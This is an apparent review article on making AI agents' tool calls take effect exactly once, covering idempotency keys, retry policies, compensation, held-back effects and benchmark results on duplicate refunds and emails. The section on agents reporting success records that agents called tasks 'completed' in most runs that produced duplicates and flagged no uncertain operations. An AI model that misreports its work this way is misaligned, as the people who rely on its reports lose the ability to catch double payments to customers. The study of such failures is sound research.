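| Sends it again with the same key | $40 | $40 | $40 | Yes |
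| Sends it again with a new key or none | $40 | $80 | $80 | No |
| Leaves it as unknown | $0 | $40 | $40 | No retry |

An unprotected retry gives the right result in the first state, but only by luck, because the runtime has the same evidence in all three states.

Evidence that a call had no effect can justify retrying it without an idempotency key. If the only attempt failed with "connection refused", nothing happened. A service could also offer a lookup that reports the status of the request itself and distinguishes "pending" from "ended without effect".

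### How an idempotency key works

The runtime creates an idempotency key and sends it with the refund:

```
POST /v1/refunds
Idempotency-Key: 9f1c2d3e-5b6a-4c7d-8e9f-0a1b2c3d4e5f

charge=ch_812&amount=4000
```

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* recommends a long random string, so that two requests never get the same key by accident, and advises against putting personal data in it. In version 1 of Stripe's interface, the key works as follows:

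1. **First use.** Stripe starts executing the request and saves the status code and body of its response under the key.
2. **Replay.** If the same key arrives again, Stripe returns the saved response and makes no second refund. A runtime that lost the first reply now gets the refund's number.
3. **Changed parameters.** If the key arrives with an amount of 4500, Stripe returns an error. According to Stripe's *Requests that reuse idempotency tokens but alter request parameters* (2015), it previously returned an error only if a client reused a key for a different kind of request.
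4. **Expiry.** Stripe can remove a key once it is at least 24 hours old. After that, a request with the same key counts as new, and the customer gets another 40 dollars.

Stripe saves no result if the arguments are invalid or if the request conflicts with another one that is still executing. Invalid arguments on the only attempt mean that no refund took place. But a conflict may mean that the first copy of the refund is still executing, so the runtime should wait and then send the request again with the same key.

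Stripe also saves internal errors. If the first request ended with an HTTP 500, every retry with that key returns the same 500, and the runtime never gets a confirmation. Retrying with a new key could issue a second refund, because the first may have gone through before the error. The runtime should keep the status "unknown" and look up the refund in Stripe. In version 2 of the API, Stripe instead tries to complete the failed work when the client retries, and returns an updated response.

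How long a key lasts depends on the provider. *Idempotency*, a page from the payment company Checkout.com, gives a default of 24 hours for real payments and 120 seconds in the company's test environment. At Lead Bank, keys last 48 hours. The runtime therefore needs a key lifetime setting for each tool, and should stop resending a call well before its key expires.

### Why one key is enough

Li's Proposition 1 showed that no amount of reading back can guarantee exactly one refund if a request may be delayed without limit. Li's Proposition 2 shows that a key can:

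Suppose the service executes the call for each key at most once, returns the original outcome when it receives the same key again, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped.

Then the policy "send the request again with the same key until
a confirmation arrives" produces the effect exactly once in all
five hidden states.
```

The original request, any duplicate the network delivers and every retry carry the same key, so by (a) at most one of them has an effect. The runtime stops only when it gets a confirmation, and the service sends one only if the effect has happened, so at least one request has an effect.

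The runtime never has to find out which of the following happened. If the original request was lost, the retry makes the refund. If only the reply was lost, the retry fetches a copy of it. If the original request is late, or the network delivers a request twice, only the first copy to arrive makes the refund. If a batch of ten refunds stopped after five, the retry makes the remaining five, which is why the proposition needs (c).

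The proposition depends on two conditions that a developer could overlook. The first attempt must already carry the key, because a key added only to the retry does not link it to an earlier request sent without one. The service must also answer eventually, because during a long outage the policy creates no duplicates but does not finish.

Whether a retry is safe also depends on when the idempotency key expires. Suppose a retry makes the refund after ten seconds, but the original request is stuck in a queue and reaches Stripe 25 hours later. If Stripe has removed the key by then, it treats the original request as new and pays the refund again. The guarantee therefore still needs a limit on how long a request can be in flight, but a 24-hour limit is far easier to trust than a two-minute one. In Checkout.com's test environment, a three-minute delay would be enough to cause the duplicate refund.

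The refund run does not have to complete the policy itself within its 120 seconds. The reconciliation program can take the key from the log and resend the request an hour later, instead of only looking for the refund. It should first check that the shop still wants the refund. If an employee stopped the run because the run had picked the wrong customer, resending the request would pay that customer.

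### Who should choose the key?

The runtime should create one key for each intended action, and the model should not be able to set or change it. Zheng and colleagues' agents changed a transfer's reference number after a restart. In Li's tests, an agent sometimes made a new key for a retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one.

A model may also pick the wrong key from those it is shown. Liu and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models the original key of a request that had timed out, along with an invalid key. One model, Luna, retried with the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". The other two models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covered only four simple software tasks. A runtime that never shows keys to the model avoids this problem.

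The runtime can store the key in its log as part of the intent:

```json
{
  "case": "case_3107",
  "action": "refund",
  "key": "9f1c2d3e-5b6a-4c7d-8e9f-0a1b2c3d4e5f",
  "arguments": { "charge": "ch_812", "amount": 4000 },
  "result": null
}
```

If the model requests the refund again, the runtime finds this entry by its case and action and resends the stored arguments with the stored key. If the amount has changed to 45 dollars, the runtime rejects the request because it is no longer the same action. A later refund belongs to a new case and gets a new key.

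The entry belongs to the case because the other identifiers change too often. A restarted run has a new run number, and every call from the model has a new call number. Request numbers in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also change. Under the July 2026 revision, a client whose response stream breaks must issue the request again with a new number, according to MCP's *Key Changes* (2026). For a refund, the client should repeat the request only if the tool accepts an idempotency key, because the server may have already finished the first one.

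Some runtimes calculate the key from the call instead of storing it. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use this formula:

```
k = hash(agent, type of action, arguments, time bucket)
```

A hash function turns any input into a short code, and the same input always gives the same code. A time bucket is a period such as an hour. The formula gives the same key when the runtime repeats an identical call within one bucket. But if the model requests the confirmation email again and writes "We have refunded your $40" instead of "Your $40 refund is on its way", the different arguments produce a different key, and the mail service sends both emails. A refund repeated with an optional reason added, or a call retried just after the hour changes, would also get a new key and be carried out twice.

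The formula can also block a legitimate refund. If the customer returns two 40-dollar items from the same order, the two refund calls may be identical and fall within the same hour. They then get the same key, and Stripe returns the first refund's response without paying the second. These failures follow from the formula, though the paper's experiment did not test them.

### Operations that need no key

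Some operations are idempotent by nature, meaning that doing them twice gives the same result as doing them once. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but adding a comment to the order is not. Stripe treats requests that read or delete an object as idempotent by definition, and an idempotency key has no effect on them.

The refund tool in Li's sandbox is idempotent by nature, but each call to the shop's tool requests another 40-dollar refund from Stripe. A payment service could offer a request that sets the total refunded on a charge to 40 dollars, and repeating that request would change nothing. The shop can't safely build such a tool by reading the current total and sending the difference, because an earlier refund may still be in a queue when it reads the total.

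Even these operations can do harm if a copy arrives late. Suppose the agent sets a customer's address to 12 Elm Street, gets no reply and sets it again. A colleague then corrects it to 14 Elm Street. If the first request now arrives, it restores the wrong address. A conditional write prevents this by including the version of the record it is meant to change, so the service rejects it if the record has changed since. When the service rejects a retried conditional write, the runtime has to read the record, because its own first attempt may have made the change.

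The Model Context Protocol (MCP) labels tools that are safe to repeat with `idempotentHint`. The label is meant to allow retries after a failure, but like MCP's other labels, it is only a hint. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it knows it cannot trust.

Even an accurate label omits much of what the retry rule requires, such as how long a key lasts. The label also applies only to calls with the same arguments, and a key can be one of those arguments. A refund tool that requires a key could therefore be labelled correctly and still pay twice if the model generated a new key for the retry. Li proposes that protocols such as MCP add a standard key argument, a declared read-back for every tool that changes something, and documented limits on delays.

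These gaps have mattered more since the July 2026 revision, because MCP now uses repeated requests in normal operation. If a tool needs an answer from the user, it returns `input_required`, and the client sends the original request again with the answer attached. A tool that issued the refund before asking must not issue it again. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP", so the tool's developer has to provide it.

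### Does checking before a retry help?

Many services accept no keys. The runtime can then at least read back before it repeats a call. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built a wrapper, a layer of code around each tool, that does this and also sends a key where the service accepts one:

```
send the call with key k
repeat up to N times:
    if the reply confirms success:       report success
    if the reply is a definite failure:  report failure
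    if the reply is ambiguous:
        wait, then read back
        if the effect is there:    report success
        if the read-back is unclear:  go to the next round
        if the effect is absent:   send the call again with key k
report failure
```

The last line is a weakness because the wrapper reports failure if the read-back remains unclear, even though the refund may have gone through. In the experiments, *N* was 1, so the procedure, taken literally, would send the retry and then report failure without reading the reply. Reporting "unknown" would be correct in both cases.

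The read-back has to check the call's whole effect. A partial write may create an invoice record without its amount, so a check that only confirms the record exists would wrongly report success.

The researchers tested the wrapper on two simulated tasks, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one, the agent created and activated a customer account and sent a single welcome message. In the other, it recorded an invoice. At the low, medium and high fault levels, 5%, 20% and 35% of operations timed out after the request had been sent. Delayed visibility, partial writes and conflicts also became more common as the fault level rose. The researchers ran each combination of the two tasks, three fault levels and two methods 25 times, for a total of 300 runs.

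| Task | Faults | Runs with a duplicate, baseline | With a duplicate, wrapper | Successful runs, baseline | Successful, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

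The wrapper reduced duplicates in every row, but the comparison used a weak baseline, an agent prompted to retry failed calls without checking and to leave out keys. The results therefore show that checking is better than retrying blindly, but not how much the wrapper would help an agent that already checks. The samples are also small. The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in all settings, but by its own figures it is significant in only four of the six rows. The other two, the customer task at low and medium faults, just miss the usual 5% threshold. Success rates differ significantly only for the customer task at high faults.

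A separate test on the customer task suggests that most of the benefit came from the check. The baseline succeeded in about 58% of runs, an agent that checked but never retried in about 80%, and one that checked and then retried in about 72%. The difference between the last two may be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that the retries helped.

### Why a refunded double charge was still a double charge

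If a call has already had a wrong or duplicate effect, the runtime can try compensation, a new action that reverses the old one. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic form of this called a "saga", which divides a long job into steps, each with its own compensating step. For example, if a travel agent's program reserves a hotel and then cannot get a flight, it cancels the reservation.

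Compensating for a call often undoes only part of its effect. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend an email. The runtime should never compensate for a call whose effect is still unknown. If a 40-dollar refund never went through, taking the money back would leave the customer 40 dollars worse off.

Compensation also doesn't change what happened in the meantime. Suppose an agent is meant to charge a customer once, but charges her twice and then refunds one charge. For each required effect, Li counts how many times it happened (*x*) and how many of those remain at the end (*ℓ*). Here *x* = 2 and *ℓ* = 1. The task counts as a success because one charge remains, but it does not count as exactly once because *x* is greater than 1. The customer was short of money until the refund arrived, and her bank may have charged her for an overdraft. A test that checked only her final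 balance would miss the double charge.

### Holding effects back

A runtime can avoid some compensation by delaying effects until it knows that it wants them. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, group the calls that belong together into a transaction, which the runtime either commits (makes final) or aborts. They treat three kinds of effect differently:

| Kind of effect | When the model requests it | On commit | On abort |
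|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a hotel booking | The runtime executes it | It becomes final | The runtime compensates for it |
| Bufferable, such as a local file | The runtime stores it | The runtime applies it | The runtime discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an email | The runtime holds it | The runtime sends it | The runtime discards it |

When the runtime holds an email, the model gets a message that the email is queued. The runtime commits a transaction only when its list of effects is complete and no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. This stops two agents working on the same booking from overwriting each other's changes.

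One experiment compared Atomix with other approaches by making workflows abort for five different reasons, 100 times each, and counting the emails that were sent but should not have been. Atomix sent none of the 500 possible invalid emails, an approach that relied on compensation sent 400, and one that restored a saved state and tried again sent 200. All three delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques also sent no invalid emails, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix depends on correct descriptions of the tools, so when the email tool was deliberately misclassified, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out.

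They also tested recovery on 30 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, using GPT-4.1 and a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftovers. Restoring a saved state did about equally well, at 53%, and six other methods scored 0% to 7%. The researchers chose the fault rate to stress the methods, so these figures do not predict success rates in ordinary use.

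*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar delay to a whole task. Its runtime makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds messages and other external actions in an outbox, then checks everything together before releasing any of it. This can catch problems that no single call reveals, such as an agent reading a log that contains a password and posting a summary of it to a chat channel. In 45 workflows designed to break a policy, an agent without protection broke it every time. Cordon stopped all 45 before any harm, while stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14. These figures don't show whether Cordon prevents duplicate actions.

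Cordon was also good at undoing local changes. In 15 trials in which an agent had damaged its files, the work could continue after every Cordon rollback. With Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, the work could continue in 12 of the 15 trials after the most thorough clean-up and in none after a simple restore. When a person had to approve each risky task, Cordon made the average task about 23% slower.

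For the refund, holding effects back mainly protects the email, which the runtime can keep until Stripe confirms the payment. But the runtime must send each request eventually, and the reply can still get lost. Atomix does not claim exactly-once effects across crashes. If a transaction contains two emails, the first may go out and the second fail, and no runtime can prevent this without help from the mail service. After a crash, Cordon resends an action that has left the outbox only if it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it records the action for review or compensation.

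## How do current models and runtimes behave when an outcome is unknown?

The strongest current models almost never repeat a call by mistake if a lookup can show that it took effect. But when the request is still in transit, or the network has delivered it twice, the same models cause duplicates in more than half of test runs. Most of the evidence comes from LIMBO, a sandbox in which Li graded 25,930 agent runs against a record of their real effects.

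### How LIMBO tests an agent

In LIMBO, an agent gets a short office task and tools for six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. LIMBO has twelve kinds of task. In one, which is close to the shop's, the agent must refund a duplicate charge, leave the original charge alone and send an email. The longest needs about ten calls that change something. The agent can also wait, ask a simulated operator for help, or finish with a report. Each task ends with an instruction to make every action happen exactly once.

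The sandbox makes one chosen call go wrong in one of twelve ways. Eight of these faults produce Li's five hidden states. They include HTTP 500 errors with and without an effect, and requests that take effect late, either 90 seconds after the agent sends them or after a random delay of up to two hours. The other four faults make it clear that the call had no effect. In one of them, the service replies that it has received too many requests.

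Li tested nine models in September 2026. The same fault occurred on the same call for every model, and a program graded each run from the record of effects. Li counted six as frontier models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini were weaker. The ninth, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the combined figures. Most runs used a minimal loop, and some used one of three production runtimes.

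The duplicate rates below apply only to runs in which a fault occurred. In runs without a fault, the rate was 0.0%. How often a shop's agent would pay twice also depends on how often requests get lost or delayed, which a simulation cannot measure.

Li recorded his hypotheses and planned analyses before the main experiment but added several tests later, including those on waiting, on keys for every tool and on tasks without the "exactly once" sentence. These later tests are exploratory, so the smaller differences in their results call for some caution.

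### What happens after a timeout

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate, frontier models | Runs with a duplicate, weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| The call takes effect, but the reply is lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| The call takes effect, but the service returns HTTP 500 | 8% | 47% |
| The call takes effect 90 seconds late | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivers the call twice | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, frontier models nearly always check first whether the call took effect. If it did and only the reply is missing, they move on. They also retry when the request never reached the service. In that case, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and caused a duplicate in 0.6%.

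The same habit of checking and then retrying causes duplicates when the first request takes effect late. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn, and its request to post timed out. It checked the list of recent posts, found nothing and posted again. It then opened a ticket, emailed the team and reported the task as completed. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent sent it. On the same task with the same fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of posting again, and only one post appeared.

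Waiting did not help in the way the agents did it. Among runs with a late request, the agent repeated the call within a minute of the timeout in 297, and 69% of these ended with a duplicate. In another 123, it waited at least a minute, and all of them ended with a duplicate. Almost all of these involved services whose lists update with a delay. The agents waited for the documented delay, but they counted it from the error message rather than from when the request took effect, which they did not know.

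Redelivery produces no error for the agent to react to. All six frontier models had rates of 74% or 75%, which suggests that the services determined the result and the models' skill hardly mattered.

Models differed more when requests were late. GPT-6 Astra caused duplicates in 25% of these runs (95% interval 13% to 42%) and Grok 4.7 in 72% (55% to 85%). These estimates are rough because there are only twelve kinds of task. Even so, some models are clearly less likely than others to repeat a call whose outcome is unknown.

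Li also calculated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from each factor. Where an immediate lookup could reveal the outcome, the choice of model accounted for 53% and the tool's contract for 30%. For late and redelivered requests, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. A better model would therefore help the shop with lost replies but do little about a payment request stuck in a queue. Li made this split after seeing the results of the planned analysis, which combined all the faults and attributed 36% to the contract and 9% to the model.

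### Why an unreliable lookup was worse than none

Frontier models caused fewer duplicates with a tool that had no lookup at all than with tools whose effects they could look up:

| Kind of call | What the models usually did | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts an idempotency key | Attached a key (98% of runs) | 1.5% |
| No key, up-to-date lookup | Read back (96%) | 28% |
| No key, lagging lookup | Read back (89%) | 31% |
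| No key, no lookup | Asked the operator (87%) | 13% |

These figures combine lost replies, misleading errors, late requests and interrupted batches. When the models had no lookup, they correctly treated whether a call had taken effect as something they could not determine themselves. When a lookup was available, they relied on an empty result even though a late request could not have appeared in it yet.

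The 13% figure is less reliable than the others because only one kind of call, a post on the social network X, had no lookup. It also depends on an operator who can always find out what happened. In a separate test where the operator never answered, the overall duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator answered. Asking for help may therefore prevent duplicates partly because the agent stops repeating the call.

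When a reply was lost and the agent checked whether the call had taken effect before any retry, duplicates occurred in 0.8% of runs with an up-to-date lookup and 13.4% with a lagging one. Removing every statement about delays from the tool descriptions raised the duplicate rate from 22% to 34% in the runs tested.

The shop's confirmation email is likely to be harder to handle than the refund. Stripe accepts an idempotency key, but LIMBO's mail tool does not, and its lookup lags. If the shop's mail service works the same way, a careful agent could refund the customer once but still send her two confirmation emails.

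### What can a runtime change?

Li gave four models the same tasks under different runtime settings. The table shows exactly-once success:

| Model | No extra help | Advice in the prompt | Hidden retries | Check before a retry | Li's guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 78% | 51% | 78% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 77% | 51% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 77% | 51% | 73% | 76% |
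| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 59% | 67% | 48% | 62% | 76% |

With hidden retries, the software beneath the model resends a failed request up to three times. Average exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the second request goes out before the model receives any error and can check whether the first request took effect.

If duplicates are ignored, all four models still completed every task with hidden retries. They also used fewer tokens, and the average run took 0.7 simulated minutes instead of 1.7. A developer who compared only completed tasks, cost and speed would therefore prefer hidden retries and miss the duplicate payments to customers.

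*UndoBench* points to the same danger. Its runtime retried failed calls up to three times after a lost acknowledgement, which caused duplicates in 53% of trials with two small open Llama models, 66% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% with GLM-5.2. These rates depend heavily on which services can recognise a repeated request.

The column "Check before a retry" shows a version of the wrapper that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues designed. Li's agents could check for themselves, unlike the agents in Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' comparison, and the three frontier models did no better with the wrapper. The weaker MAI-Code gained three percentage points. Advice in the prompt helped MAI-Code more, raising its success rate from 59% to 67%.

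Li's guard adds keys where a service accepts them, allows for lagging lookups, blocks repeats that nobody can verify and notifies the model when an outcome is unknown. It raised MAI-Code to the level of the frontier models. With GPT-6 Sol, however, it increased duplicates from 50% to 71% when requests were late. GPT-6 Sol was told that the guard would check before any identical retry. It then asked the operator for help in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and read back and retried in 88% instead of 59%. Neither the read-back nor the guard's check could detect a late request, so more retries led to more duplicates.

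Li concludes that the promise made GPT-6 Sol less cautious. The change in the model's behaviour fits this explanation, but Li did not test it directly on that model. He removed the guard's messages only for the two models that the guard helped most, and the duplicate rate there stayed at 36%. The effect may therefore be specific to one model. A developer should still test the wording of such messages, because a reassuring message could change how the model handles the customer's money.

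The choice of runtime product made little difference to the duplicate rate, which was 27% for GitHub's Copilot CLI, 29% for Hermes, 30% for Codex and 26% for the minimal loop. UndoBench also found nearly equal results for two ways of running an agent. Li restricted the runtimes to LIMBO's tools where he could and gave them the same instructions, which removed some of their ordinary differences. Token use still differed, with a Codex run using about 153,000 tokens and a run in the minimal loop about 12,000.

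A runtime can also calculate the next step and suggest it to the model. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two locally run models in 58 matched pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, a planning program recommended the next action, while in the other the prompt only told the model to use the evidence. The same safety check blocked forbidden actions in both.

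With the planner, 30 of the 58 runs ended with enough evidence to prove that the task was safely complete, compared with 9 without it. The planner therefore helped agents finish their work without loosening the safety check. But it had a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including possible delays, and a shop rarely has such a list for its payment service.

### Keys on every tool

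Even a perfect runtime could not have prevented all of LIMBO's duplicates. Li simulated such a runtime, which had information about requests still in flight and suppressed any unnecessary repeat. It reached only 87% exactly-once success, mainly because it could not stop the network from delivering a request twice to a service that accepts no idempotency keys.

Li then changed the services so that every call that needed a key could have one. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs without further help, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for redelivery. When the guard also attached keys, exactly-once success reached 99%.

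The same change cut GPT-5.6 Sol's duplicate rates from 35–37% to zero in all three production runtimes. Li tested only this model in all three, but the service checks the keys, so there is little reason to expect the runtime to matter.

UndoBench independently supports this. It added keys to all twelve test workflows, and recovery after a lost acknowledgement rose from 33% to 97%, with no duplicates. The recovery rates count only trials in which the model could do the task when there was no fault. Most of the remaining failures came from models giving empty or invalid replies before any tool call.

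Earlier work had reached similar conclusions. Li reports that Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) found that five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. The study compared pairs of runs in which the agent received the same timeout but the call had taken effect in only one. Sanjana Gopnal Swamy's *IdempotencyBench* (2026) used scripted agents to argue that exactly-once behaviour depends on the software that carries out the calls, not the prompt. Li's experiments add evidence from newer models and show which faults those models can handle without keys.

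A key works only if the service handles it properly, as Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, demonstrated with a simulated service that checked only for completed requests. For the refund, the failure would go as follows:

1. The first request arrives. The service finds no completed request with its key, accepts it and puts it in a queue.
2. The runtime times out and resends the refund with the same key.
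3. The service still finds no completed request, so it makes the refund.
4. The first request leaves the queue. The service does not check the key again and makes a second refund.

To prevent this, the service must reserve the key as soon as it accepts the first request. Retinraj built the faulty service to expose the problem, so the test does not show how common it is. A developer who relies on keys should ask the provider what happens when two requests with the same key overlap.

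### How long is it worth waiting?

A runtime can also wait before it reads back and retries. Li tested this in two sets of runs. In one, late requests always took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, they took effect after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Method | Exactly-once success, 90-second delay | Exactly-once success, varying delay | Average time per run, varying delay |
|---|---|---|---|
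| No extra help | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every tool | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Keys and the guard | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

When every delay was 90 seconds, waiting two minutes was better than using keys. A one-minute wait was too short because the runtime checked before the request had taken effect.

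When delays varied, even an hour was not enough, because 18% of the late requests in Li's runs took longer. The exact success rates depend on the range of delays Li chose. Real services may usually be faster, or occasionally much slower.

The keys failed to prevent duplicates only when agents left them out of the first attempt or changed them. In 432 cases, an agent repeated a late call with its original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 cases, the agent had sent no key with its first attempt, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. The agent changed the key in two more cases, and both produced duplicates. According to Li, a runtime that sets the key itself would avoid both problems. For the shop, using a key would also be quicker than waiting an hour and would not depend on guessing how slow Stripe can be.

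### Agents report success after a duplicate

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate. The agent reported the task as "completed" in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, so an employee who read the report would have had no reason to check.

Some of these reports were wrong because the agent lacked the information to correct them. After a redelivery, the agent has received only a success message. When a request arrives late, the second effect may occur after the report is written. But an agent that has repeated a timed-out call has enough information to tell that the first request might still take effect, and it could list the call as uncertain. Better models may improve reports of repeated calls, but they cannot report a redelivery that nothing in the run revealed.

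The agents also showed no sign of taking more care when an effect could not be undone. After an unclear error, they repeated irreversible calls, such as emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, and reversible calls in 6.3%. The difference may be due to chance, but the results give the shop no reason to expect the model to take extra care with the confirmation email because it can't be unsent.

### How much depends on the wording?

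To find out whether the "exactly once" sentence made agents unusually careful, Li removed it for six models and repeated the same tasks:

| Fault | Duplicates with the sentence | Duplicates without it |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup can settle the outcome | 12% | 22% |
| The request is late | 58% | 71% |
| The network delivers the request twice | 74% | 75% |

Without the sentence about duplicates, the weaker models' duplicate rate rose from 29% to 51% when a lookup could have shown whether the call had taken effect. The frontier models' rate rose only from 4% to 7%. LIMBO's main results may therefore be too favourable for agents whose instructions don't mention duplicates, particularly if the shop uses a cheaper model.

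A similar instruction can also stop an agent from finishing its task. In Retinraj's tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had to recover from a call with an unknown outcome, which was meant to send an invoice, open a ticket or charge a customer. When the first request had never taken effect, they completed 39 of 576 tasks under the original wording. They completed all 576 after Retinraj explained that "exactly one" referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts, and added a recovery procedure.

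A follow-up tested the two additions separately. Under the original wording, the models completed 10 of 288 tasks. The explanation alone raised this to 276, and the recovery procedure alone to 288. The models had apparently understood a limit on refunds as a limit on refund requests. By contrast, LIMBO's agents completed nearly every task when the first request was lost, but the tasks and prompts were different.

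With both additions, Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 completed all 720 of their runs without a duplicate. The prompt had told them exactly when to check, retry and stop, so the runs show that they can follow a recovery procedure but not whether they would work one out themselves. The shop could include such a procedure in its task: "The customer must receive one refund in total. If the outcome is unknown, check its status. Retry only through the runtime, which will reuse the original key."

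The description of a key can matter too. In RetryBench, where a model makes a single decision after a timeout, the label on an invalid second key changed how often GPT-5.6 Luna retried safely with the original one. The full results of Liu and colleagues also show what Luna did instead:

| Description of the second key | Retried with the original key | Retried without protection | Left the outcome unresolved |
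|---|---|---|---|
| No second key | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alternative key string" | 39 of 40 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 of 40 | 0 | 18 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 of 40 | 11 | 19 |

The "unrelated" label caused no unprotected retries, but it made Luna give up on a safe retry in almost half the cases.

The pattern was the same when Liu and colleagues tried three other phrases of each kind. Luna reused the original key in 113 of 120 decisions with neutral descriptions, but in only 27 of 120 when the invalid key was called some kind of recovery key. The labels had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. All three models had reasoning switched off, so Luna might do better with it on.

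The order of the choices also had an effect. In another test, the prompts offered no key and said little or nothing about how reliable the lookup was. With prompts that called the evidence "weak", GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry in 79% of decisions when "retry" came first in the list and 97% when it came later. GPT-5.4 chose to retry in 56% and 78%, respectively. Most of the difference came from two of the four tasks, and the cause is unclear. A developer who gives a model a list of recovery options should therefore test more than one order.

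Testing a single decision can also overstate how well an agent will behave. In a supporting RetryBench test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls, it caused duplicates in 65% of runs with late requests. The tasks and settings differed, so the two results are not directly comparable. But an agent that correctly leaves a refund alone after the first timeout may still request it again a few steps later, and a test that ends after one decision would miss the second payment.
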